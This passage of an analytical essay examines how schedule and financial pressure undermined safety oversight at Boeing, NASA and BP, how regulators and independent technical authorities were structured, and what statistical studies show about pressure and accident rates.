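
Pierson met Campbell five weeks later. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell that the military would stop temporarily for problems like these, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept raising output and brought back retired workers to help.

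The Lion Air aircraft crashed three months after the meeting, but the timing does not show that conditions at Renton caused the crash. A mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the faulty sensor, a refurbished part from another aircraft, the day before. That does not explain why a nearly new aircraft needed a replacement sensor. Boeing denied any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes, and there is little evidence of one, so his warning is more useful for understanding the factory than for explaining the two accidents.

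### Did Boeing know the danger?

Boeing maintained that the MAX had met the FAA's rules, and an FAA draft review in February 2019 found no violations. Boeing also said it had not been required to share the documents that recorded the ten-second test. Both points may well be right, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded from them that the rules were inadequate. That conclusion is fair, but it does little to excuse Boeing, because a company can comply with a disclosure rule and still know that the regulator would want to hear about a test its own pilot called catastrophic.

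The evidence for amoral calculation is stronger here than at NASA or on the Deepwater Horizon, at least where training is concerned. Boeing employees seem to have calculated the cost of training carefully. They wrote that calling MCAS new might cost money, and knowingly chose another description to avoid that. The evidence that they knowingly risked a crash is weaker, because they seem to have hardly considered the danger. The engineer who foresaw pilots fighting MCAS did not classify it as a safety problem, and Teal did not know the relevant facts.

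A slow drift in standards also explains this case poorly, because Boeing was already resisting simulator training in 2011. It made the training promise at the start and held to it as the aircraft changed. MCAS did expand in steps, from a system for high speeds to a stronger one that also worked at low speeds, without a new analysis of how it could fail.

### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug is a panel of about 29 by 59 inches that fills an emergency exit opening on aircraft that do not need the exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The other 169 people aboard were unhurt, and the pilots landed safely.

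The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing from the plug before the flight. Without them, the plug had crept upward on each earlier flight until it came free. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the error to Renton. Workers opened the plug on September 18, 2023, so that others could repair nearby rivets, and someone closed it the next day. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for certain technicians, but none of them was at work when the plug was closed.

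Nobody had filled in the form recording the plug's removal. Boeing's system required an inspection only if that form was filled in, so one omission defeated both safeguards. Any one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators never found out who had put the plug back without them.

The NTSB adopted its findings in June 2025, and AirlineRatings' *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout* dates the final report to July 10. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* identifies the probable cause as Boeing's failure to give factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow its parts removal process consistently. The board added that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with that process.

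This statement of cause does not mention the production schedule, so the accident is weaker evidence of production pressure than Pierson's letter might suggest. It does support his broader concern, raised five years earlier about the same factory, that workers were not reliably following procedures. Unlike in the MCAS case, nobody had to weigh a safety feature against a promise, and the accident followed from a routine job that went wrong and left no record for anyone to check.

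The board made 19 new recommendations, including an independent review of safety culture in Boeing's airliner business and a design change that would make it harder to leave a plug unsecured. It also found inadequacies in the safety management system that Boeing had run voluntarily for two years before the accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that board members wanted employees throughout the company to understand Boeing's safety plan as well as its executives did. The FAA responded that it had fundamentally changed its oversight of Boeing since the accident.

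### Fines and production rates

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for hundreds of alleged quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The fines equaled about a quarter of Moody's estimate of Boeing's profit on a single MAX. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who checked aircraft on the agency's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is true, it is more direct evidence of schedule pressure than anything the NTSB found about the door plug.

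Limits on production probably matter more to Boeing. After the door-plug accident, the FAA capped MAX output at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. CAPA's *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate* reports that Boeing later completed a review with the FAA for an increase to 47. On September 16, 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was working at that rate but was "not stable yet", and that steadying production was taking longer than he had expected.

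Boeing's next target is 52 aircraft a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. The Renton factory was moving toward the same rate when Pierson asked Boeing to stop. This time Boeing also plans to use a new line in Everett, Washington, and it has so far postponed the date when the factory was not ready.

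## Why safety staff and regulators did not stop the work, and what gives them the power to

NASA had safety offices at its space centers, a federal agency oversaw drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX. None of them stopped the work that led to the accidents. Over the years they had lost either the information they needed to object or the power to enforce an objection.

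### NASA's safety offices

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. In *The Silent Safety Program*, the commission describes how weak that staff had become. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had 20 people at headquarters. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

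Safety staff at the centers worked for the people they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the director of reliability reported to the head of engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the managers who prepared the shuttle for flight.

NASA had cut these safety offices partly because it thought an "operational" shuttle would need less checking, but more flights produced more problems and left less time to deal with each one. Challenger's crew took off planning to land at Kennedy, unaware that a wheel brake had failed seriously on the previous flight. NASA had suspended landings at Kennedy nine months earlier because of a similar fault.

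The most damaging gap was probably in trend analysis. Marshall's safety office had the records of O-ring damage, but nobody put them together. Wiley Bunn, who ran the office, said that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you". The commission thought an effective safety program might have prevented the accident. This is plausible but hard to prove, because managers who had seen the burned rings continued the flights and could have overruled a safety office that worked for them.

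NASA created a new safety office at headquarters in July 1986, but did not give it direct authority over safety staff at the centers. Most of the funding for those staff still came from the programs they checked. Congress's audit office criticized this arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found it still in place. Programs "bought" safety services from the centers, so how closely a program was checked depended partly on its budget. One official at Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

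From 1996, NASA also handed much of the safety work to its main shuttle contractor. NASA went from inspecting the work directly to reviewing the contractor's results, and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

Nobody invited safety staff to the conference call before Challenger's launch. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the important meetings, where they listened and agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought they had little choice, because they depended on the shuttle program for money and could not do their own detailed analysis.

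### Structural secrecy

Managers can miss a warning even when everyone below them is honest. Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's methods of dividing work and passing on information keep people from understanding what is happening in other parts of it. Each specialist knows one part of a problem. Their managers oversee too many parts to read every analysis, so they rely on summaries, and the managers above them rely on summaries of those summaries.

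If each summary keeps 70 percent of the doubts in the one before, only 24 percent (0.7⁴) are left after four summaries. Each summary usually keeps the conclusion, because the next reader wants to know it. Senior managers therefore tend to receive the conclusion without most of the reasons to question it.

At a launch review in July 1985, Marshall's staff told Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at NASA headquarters, about O-ring erosion in a nozzle joint and said the remedy was to raise the pressure of the leak test. Nobody told him that the higher pressure probably blew holes in the protective putty, or that all four nozzle joints already tested at that pressure had eroded. Apparently nobody told him that the field joints had no reliable backup seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that he had been misled, but not on purpose.

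Reporting rules can have the same effect. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centers to tell the shuttle program office about most flight safety problems and trends. The director of safety at Johnson had proposed the change, and later said he was trying to streamline the system. Marshall still sent its monthly problem lists to many people in 1984 and 1985, but none of them worked in the program office.

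The analysis of the foam strike on Columbia also shrank. Engineers cut their briefing to 40 minutes, and mission managers then heard a three-minute version. One slide had a reassuring title about test data indicating "conservatism", but its last line gave the foam's size as 640 times that of a test piece. (The true figure was closer to 400.) NASA's problem database also left out foam strikes that nobody had classified as anomalies, so anyone looking there for a trend would have found only the cases that somebody had already thought important.

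Structural secrecy does not explain why NASA headquarters let flights continue after it had received a full history of the O-ring damage, or why Boeing's staff deliberately played down MCAS. A safety office with access to the original data could catch details that summaries leave out, but it would still need the power to act on them.

### The regulator that collected the revenue

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced safety rules. It brought in about $13 billion a year, one of the government's largest sources of non-tax revenue. Strict regulation could slow drilling and reduce the income that Congress and successive presidents expected. The national commission on the Macondo blowout concluded that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety.

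The agency also lacked the staff and expertise to question what companies told it. BP needed the agency's permission to set Macondo's upper cement plug unusually deep, and got it in less than 90 minutes. In 1991 the agency had proposed requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry objected and the systems remained voluntary for almost 20 years.

The regulator's rules did not require the pressure test that the rig crew misread, so even an honest inspector from a well-staffed agency could have visited the rig that evening and found no violation in how the crew ran the test.

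The Interior Department announced in May 2010 that it would break up the Minerals Management Service. By October 2011 it had put revenue, leasing and safety under three separate bodies. Britain had already moved offshore safety out of its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had created a separate safety regulator in 2004.

After Macondo, the US government made safety management systems and negative-pressure tests compulsory, and it split its offshore regulator to create a separate safety bureau. The split did not by itself create a capable regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new bureau had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Disasters like Macondo are also so rare that several years without one are weak evidence that the reforms worked.

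### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work to industry for more than 50 years. Manufacturers' engineers know their own products best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to repeat their work. The US safety record was also excellent, with only one passenger death on US airlines from 2010 to 2018.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX (32 percent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). These counts don't measure how many of the delegated tasks were critical.

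In a Boeing survey that same month, 39 percent of the employees who did this work said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of them had raised concerns inside Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. This is an example of structural secrecy across two organizations, in which the FAA was unaware of a problem known to the people who checked aircraft on its behalf.

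FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. On the 737 MAX, the specialists wanted more protection for the rudder cables because they worried that fragments from a burst engine could cut them. On the 787, Boeing removed some of the wing's lightning protection. It built about 40 aircraft with the change before the FAA approved it, according to a 2019 letter to the agency from the committee's leaders.

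In both cases, accepting the specialists' view would have meant more work for Boeing. The managers who overruled them were not necessarily wrong, since somebody has to settle disagreements, and neither decision has caused a crash. But the pattern worried the FAA's own staff. In a survey reported in early 2020, 56 percent of employees in its certification service said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The two MAX crashes may have made them more critical, but that is still a large share to say this about their own employer.

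Boeing's financial penalties had been too small to make much difference. In 2015 the company settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, plus another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 alone was nearly $20 billion.

### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, gives those engineers the right to contact the agency directly, and bans managers from interfering with their work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose information about critical systems and protects their employees who report safety problems.

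The law has not ended the pressure. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit that acts for the FAA had made retaliation less likely but still left opportunities for it. The FAA also alleges that a Boeing employee was pressured to approve a non-compliant 737 MAX about three years after the law passed, although the FAA did eventually learn of the pressure.

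Congress also loosened one of the law's own deadlines. The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, and argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX models had the same cockpit. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted both models but required Boeing to add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Boeing's argument was reasonable, and the extra features may well make the aircraft safer, but Congress still waived the requirement for a company that was running late.

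The FAA can also take delegated work back. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, under an arrangement in which Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the aircraft its own inspectors check with the ones Boeing approves.

### An independent technical authority

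The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA transfer control of technical rules from the people who managed budgets and launch dates to an independent technical authority. The authority would have its own funding from headquarters and the sole power to grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. In October 2002, shuttle managers had classified a foam strike as less serious than an anomaly, which removed an important protection. Under the proposal, they could not have made that decision on their own.

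The proposal borrowed from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for preventing submarines from sinking through flooding.

| | Shuttle program in 2003 | SUBSAFE | Proposal for NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can waive a technical rule | The shuttle program | Program managers, only with approval from the technical authority and the organization that verifies compliance | The technical authority alone |
| Who controls the checkers' money | Largely the shuttle program | A structure fairly well protected from budget pressure | NASA headquarters |
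| Who verifies safety | Reviews that the program largely controls | A separate compliance organization | The technical authority |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no responsibility for cost or schedule. Air Force launches had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, and the board credited the independent checks. The checks probably helped, but the two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, such as the age of their rockets and how much customers would pay for reliability.

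NASA set up a version of the technical authority after the accident. An early test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam might come off another part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter.

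The flight returned safely. Whether or not Griffin was right, the new arrangement had improved on 1986 and 2003, because the person who made the decision heard the objection and the reasons for it directly from the people who objected, and took responsibility for overruling them. But he could still overrule them, so their power was closer to a formal warning than to a veto.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out only loss rates above about 13 percent per flight, so the record cannot show how much the reform helped.

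### SUBSAFE and its limits

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard, and the Navy started SUBSAFE two months later. The program covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Builders must produce records, such as test results and inspection reports, proving that each part meets its requirements.

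Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had not received full SUBSAFE certification. The record is impressive, though other improvements in submarine design and training must account for some of it.

SUBSAFE works partly because it has a short list of requirements, which its staff can enforce strictly. The list is short because the program does not cover collisions, most fires and some other dangers at sea. NASA's shuttle managers had thousands of critical parts and could not give each one that much attention.

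The Navy could also get some useful work from a submarine that had not yet passed its new certification, by limiting how deep it could dive and how it could maneuver. NASA had no similar option. A shuttle either launches or stays on the ground, so refusing a waiver meant giving up the whole flight.

The Navy's practice of training staff on past accidents is easier to copy. It teaches them about the loss of the submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion*. From 1996 its nuclear reactor program also taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, while NASA, according to the Columbia board, was not using its own accidents to train new engineers and future managers.

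Even strict requirements depend on honest records. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines for more than 30 years. She pleaded guilty in 2021. One of the tests was done at −100 degrees Fahrenheit, which she said she had thought was a stupid requirement. The Navy spent extra money and time checking its submarines, but no submarine is known to have sunk because of her castings.

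### Permission to stop

Many companies give every employee the authority to stop work that looks unsafe. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could halt an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators found this untrue in practice. Members of the team studying the foam strike feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. Other engineers, worried about a damaged landing gear, ran simulations after hours.

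The Deepwater Horizon's crew had the same authority. In a survey on the rig about a month before the explosion, 46 percent of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission. The surveyors nevertheless rated the rig as relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

People also leave this authority unused because stopping the job is riskier for them than for the company. Two hours of the Deepwater Horizon's time cost about $44,000. Suppose crews stop for two hours on 100 occasions because of ambiguous warnings, and one of those stops prevents a $100 million accident. The stops cost $4.4 million, so the company gains more than 20 times what it spends. But 99 of the 100 people who called a stop delayed the job for nothing, and the other person may appear to have done the same because the accident never happened.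 A company that wants people to use this authority has to reward reasonable stops even when they turn out to be unnecessary.

During Macondo's pressure test, the men on the rig thought the well was sealed and so saw no reason to stop the job. Fear was probably not the main problem. The crew already had the authority to stop work, which the US regulator made compulsory offshore in 2013. That requirement may help workers who are afraid to stop a job.

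### Limits written in advance

A written limit for going ahead, often called a go/no-go criterion, helps with mistaken beliefs as well as fear. If any pressure above zero counts as a failed test under the procedure, the crew does not have to agree on what caused it. After Macondo, the US regulator required companies to submit their test procedure and pass criteria with their permit applications, so engineers would set the criteria before the rig was waiting to leave.

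No temperature limit had been set for the booster joints, so Thiokol's engineers had to propose one the night before Challenger's launch, when it looked like an obstacle rather than a precaution. Nobody had told Columbia's engineers what would make pictures of the wing "mandatory", either.

Limits set in advance have two weaknesses. People cannot write a limit for a danger they have not imagined, and the people under pressure may be able to change the limit. Mulloy, for example, waived his own launch constraint on the shuttle boosters six times. A written limit protects much better when someone who is not responsible for the schedule has to approve any change.

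### Can outsiders know enough?

A serious objection to independent checking is that the people who do the work nearly always know more about it than the people who check it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted this, and described safety staff who had to either approve the shuttle program's analysis or argue against people with more information. In *The Silent Safety Program*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no sign that NASA's outside safety panel had ever examined the booster joint in detail. The panel was independent enough, but it had to consider the whole shuttle.

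Outsiders can know enough to judge the work if someone pays for the expertise. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it followed each launch from the design stage. At Marshall, Leon Ray understood the flaw in the booster joint better than the contractor's engineers, but he had no power to insist on a new design. Giving him that power would probably have done more to protect Challenger than adding another committee.

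A regulator that cannot afford such expertise has to rely on the manufacturer's engineers. It can still protect them from their managers and make sure they report to the regulator directly. The 2020 law takes this approach with the FAA, and it seems more realistic than ending delegation.

### When checks become paperwork

New rules can also become routine, as happened with the form nobody filled in before the door-plug accident. NASA added boards and reviews after Challenger, and by 2003 they had created false confidence. Everyone responsible signed the certificate for each launch, and the Columbia investigators thought this left no one really accountable.

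In his theory of normal accidents, Charles Perrow argued that extra safeguards can make failures in complex systems more likely, because they add connections that nobody fully understands. The Columbia investigators took this argument seriously and warned that more layers of protection are not always the best choice. Their main proposal would have moved an existing power to different people, though it also required a new organization to hold that power.

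Outsiders can't easily tell when a review has become a formality. Reviewers who have approved everything for ten years may have received excellent work, or they may have stopped looking for problems. An organization can find out by occasionally sending them a case with a known serious flaw.

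## Whether pressure raises accident risk beyond the famous cases

People study Challenger, Columbia, Macondo and the 737 MAX because they ended in accidents. No commission investigates an organization that fell behind schedule, cut its testing budget and had no accident, so nobody knows how many of these there are.

Studying only accidents makes it hard to tell whether pressure causes them or is simply common everywhere. If 90 percent of high-hazard organizations worked under heavy schedule pressure and pressure had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find heavy pressure in about 90 percent of disasters. The chart of O-ring damage had the same gap because it left out the undamaged flights.

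In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX to draw lessons for AI companies. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organizations that have had no disaster do not release that kind of record. They accept that their cases cannot show how often the same process ends in failure.

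Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias, because knowing the outcome makes a danger look more obvious than it was at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Of those who had to decide beforehand, 24 percent thought the city should pay for an extra precaution, while 57 percent of those who learned that a flood had followed called the city negligent for not paying. Similarly, the BP engineer's "who cares, it's done" reads very differently after the explosion than it would have if there had been none.

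Statistical studies avoid much of this trouble because they measure pressure the same way at every company, whether or not it had an accident, and don't require anyone to judge whether a particular manager was reckless. But the claim that pressure raises risk could mean that it injures more workers, makes rare disasters more likely, or gradually loosens an organization's standards, and good evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

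### Debt and shortage of cash

Injuries are common enough to study statistically. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched a US government survey of workplace injuries with company accounts, which gave them 43,721 annual records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. An injury counted if it needed more than first aid, or if the worker lost consciousness, missed work or could not carry out normal duties.

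One study examined whether workplaces became more dangerous when the companies that owned them went deeper into debt. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt, equal to about 22 percent of a company's assets, was associated with an injury rate 5.6 percent above the average in the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5 percent above average.

A company with a lot of heavy machinery may have both more debt and more injuries, because machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral. To address this, Cohn and Wardlaw compared each of the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once with itself in other years. They also found that injuries followed debt but did not precede it, so companies probably had not borrowed because of the cost of injuries. Even so, they warned against treating the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.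 A lack of cash, which should have had a similar effect, no longer predicted injuries once they compared each workplace with itself.

They therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- When lending froze in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
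- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

Each test matched affected workplaces with similar ones that the event had not touched. The results implied that one standard deviation more cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The oil test is the weakest because it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But each event affected different companies, and it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would produce the same pattern all three times.

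Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that safety spending pays off slowly and companies generally do not track it. A manager who is short of cash can cut training or put off replacing a worn cable, and the accounts will not show what the company has lost. Lenders can add to this pressure. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its creditors gain more say over how it spends money, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the cost cutting that follows makes ordinary employees less safe.

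In an earlier study, from 2003, Filer and Golbe found, by contrast, that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US safety rules. Their sample was small, they did not compare each company with itself over time, and they counted violations instead of injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule, which might account for the difference.

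### Just meeting the forecast

Debt puts slow pressure on a company. A publicly traded company also faces pressure much more like that of a launch date, because stock analysts forecast its earnings for each period and investors sell its shares when it falls short. In 2004 eBay missed a quarterly forecast by one cent and its shares fell 22 percent.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked at companies that exactly met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts. Some of these companies will have done so by cutting costs and pushing for more output in the last weeks of the reporting period. In an article carried by Metroforensics (2017), the researchers describe their data as 35,350 annual records from the workplaces of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They report in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017),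 that the injury rate at these companies was about 12 percent higher than at others. At a workplace that ordinarily has 40 injuries a year, that would mean about five more.

The comparison group includes companies that missed the forecast as well as companies that beat it comfortably, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation for this result. Injuries were higher where companies had cut discretionary spending, such as training, and where each employee produced more. The link was weaker where injuries are harder for managers to overlook, namely in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

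Companies that barely meet a forecast may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. For example, a careless management might both manipulate its accounts and neglect its workers. However, the comparison group included companies that pushed their staff hard and still missed the forecast, which would make the effect of pressure look smaller than it is.

Attention from analysts can also have the opposite effect. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The findings are compatible because scrutiny from analysts is different from pressure to meet their published forecasts, and a company can face both.

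### When business is good

Production pressure can come from a shortage of money or from a sudden rise in the value of a company's product. Either may lead the company to cut corners, and the two kinds of pressure should peak at opposite times.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) combines the prices of 16 metals with quarterly injury reports from every US metal mine from 1983 to 2015. World prices help isolate the effect of demand on safety because a single American mine cannot influence them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminum abroad, and the price fell for reasons unrelated to safety at US mines.

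When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent. Government inspectors also found 0.13 percent more violations overall and 0.05 percent more that they blamed on the employer's negligence or deliberate action. Metal prices move a lot, and if the same relation holds for large changes, a doubling of the price would raise the injury rate by about 11 percent.

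When metal prices are high, an hour of safety training costs the mine more in lost revenue, and it becomes worthwhile to dig in unstable ground that was not worth mining at lower prices. The mines also hired workers and lengthened hours, but Charles and colleagues found that neither newer staff nor longer hours fully explained the injuries. Miners also do not seem to have rushed to earn more, since few were paid by the amount they dug.

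They then looked at mines whose owner also had a mine producing a different metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the owner had more money to spend, but an hour of digging at the first mine was worth no more than before. Injuries at the first mine fell. So extra money makes work safer, as Cohn and Wardlaw found, but a greater reward for producing makes it more dangerous, and in these mines the second effect was larger. A rich company whose product is in high demand can therefore be under as much pressure as one that is nearly bankrupt.

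Coal mines offer a test of what happens when managers have more reason to avoid accidents. After a disaster, managers of nearby mines expect an accident of their own to have worse consequences for them. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found that in the second year after a disaster, mines in the same state were 11 percent less productive and had accident rates 18 to 80 percent lower. The range is very wide, but the result suggests that mines had been giving up some safety for output. By the usual methods of valuing lives and injuries, the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the gain in safety. Many people will dislike this comparison, but an economist could fairly use it to argue that trading safety for production is not always a mistake.

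These results support the claim about injuries fairly well. They come from different industries and use different measures of pressure, and most of the effects are between 5 and 12 percent. An effect of that size matters to the people who get hurt, but it is far too small to make an injury likely at any one workplace in a given week.

### From injuries to crashes

Most workplace injuries are sprains, bruises, cuts and fractures, which, as at BP, are a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

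Airline accidents are closer to the disasters that matter here. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or did substantial damage to an aircraft, and compared the number with the airline's operating margin in the year before. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. Her model was

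expected accidents = departures × e^(*a* + *b* × margin + other factors)

where the other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. If *b* is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents.

Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. An airline whose margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher would have about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is not very precise, with a 95 percent interval running from about 14 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the effect became larger and clearer when she compared each airline with its own record in other years, so better managers at some airlines can't easily explain it.

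Most of the link Rose found between profit and accidents came from smaller airlines. She found no clear link for the largest ones. Rose suggested that regulators may watch big airlines more closely, or that big airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. Either way, NASA, BP and Boeing have more in common with large airlines than with small ones. She also saw no rise in accident risk after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although competition increased the pressure on them.

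A later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. For every 10 percent by which profit missed or exceeded the target, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Madsen did not think anyone was consciously cutting safety spending to reach the target.

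Airlines that were doing very badly were more dangerous in Rose's data but safer in Madsen's. The two studies used different periods and measures, and it isn't obvious which is right. Madsen's result resembles the one on earnings forecasts, where danger was also greatest close to the target, because an airline that is certain to miss its goal has nothing to gain from another shortcut.

### Too few disasters to count

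Rose's 35 airlines averaged 0.165 fatal accidents each per year, or about 120 in total over the whole period, compared with roughly 980 accidents of all kinds. Her estimate for fatal accidents was in the same direction and larger, but much less precise. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a study by Nie and Zhao in which more workers died at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. The statistical evidence on deadly accidents goes little further than this, and most of those deaths were presumably not in major disasters.

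The method doesn't work for events as rare as reactor meltdowns. Suppose that pressure doubles the chance of a disaster and that half of all reactors are under pressure. A researcher would need about 70 disasters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If a reactor that isn't under pressure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, a fleet of 100 reactors would take more than 4,500 years to produce that many.

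Pressure could therefore double the risk of a catastrophe without any statistical study detecting it, or it could equally well have no effect. Extending the results on injuries to disasters requires arguing that both have the same causes. This is plausible for some causes, since tired crews and postponed maintenance can lead to both hand injuries and blowout preventer failures. It is less plausible for a design decision like relying on one angle sensor, which would never have shown up in Boeing's injury figures.

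### Nuclear plants that ran more

The best evidence that pressure need not reduce safety comes from the nuclear industry. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned the US reactors, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs. The utilities then sold about half of the reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale markets, and many people worried that the new owners would cut corners.

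In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, which let her subtract national trends that affected both groups. Safety improved at the sold reactors. In a summary of the paper, Hausman (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious penalties from the regulator and less radiation exposure for staff. The sold plants also produced more electricity. Other researchers had estimated the increase at 10 percentage points, or over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the effect on output with more years of data.

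A reactor can run more hours and also become safer because it is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour more than the electricity costs to produce. Each day of shutdown then loses $720,000 (1,000 × 24 × $30), and a month loses about $21.6 million. Spending $2 million on maintenance pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a month-long shutdown by ten percentage points. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to prevent shutdowns. Hausman thinks the new owners improved their management and maintenance to keep the plants running, and that this improved safety too.

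The argument depends on small faults stopping production. At a reactor they often do, because equipment trips or the regulator orders a shutdown. On the Deepwater Horizon, an abnormal pressure reading didn't stop work unless someone decided to stop, and space shuttle engineers found a burned O-ring only after the flight had succeeded. The same desire to keep producing can therefore lead a plant manager to fix a valve and a rig crew to explain away a gauge reading.

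Hausman cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she assumed that it rises and falls with fires and unplanned power changes. She adds that owners would not pay the full cost of a disaster, so they still need a strict regulator with the power to shut them down. She also warns that the owner of a plant about to close may neglect repairs because it has no future profits to protect.

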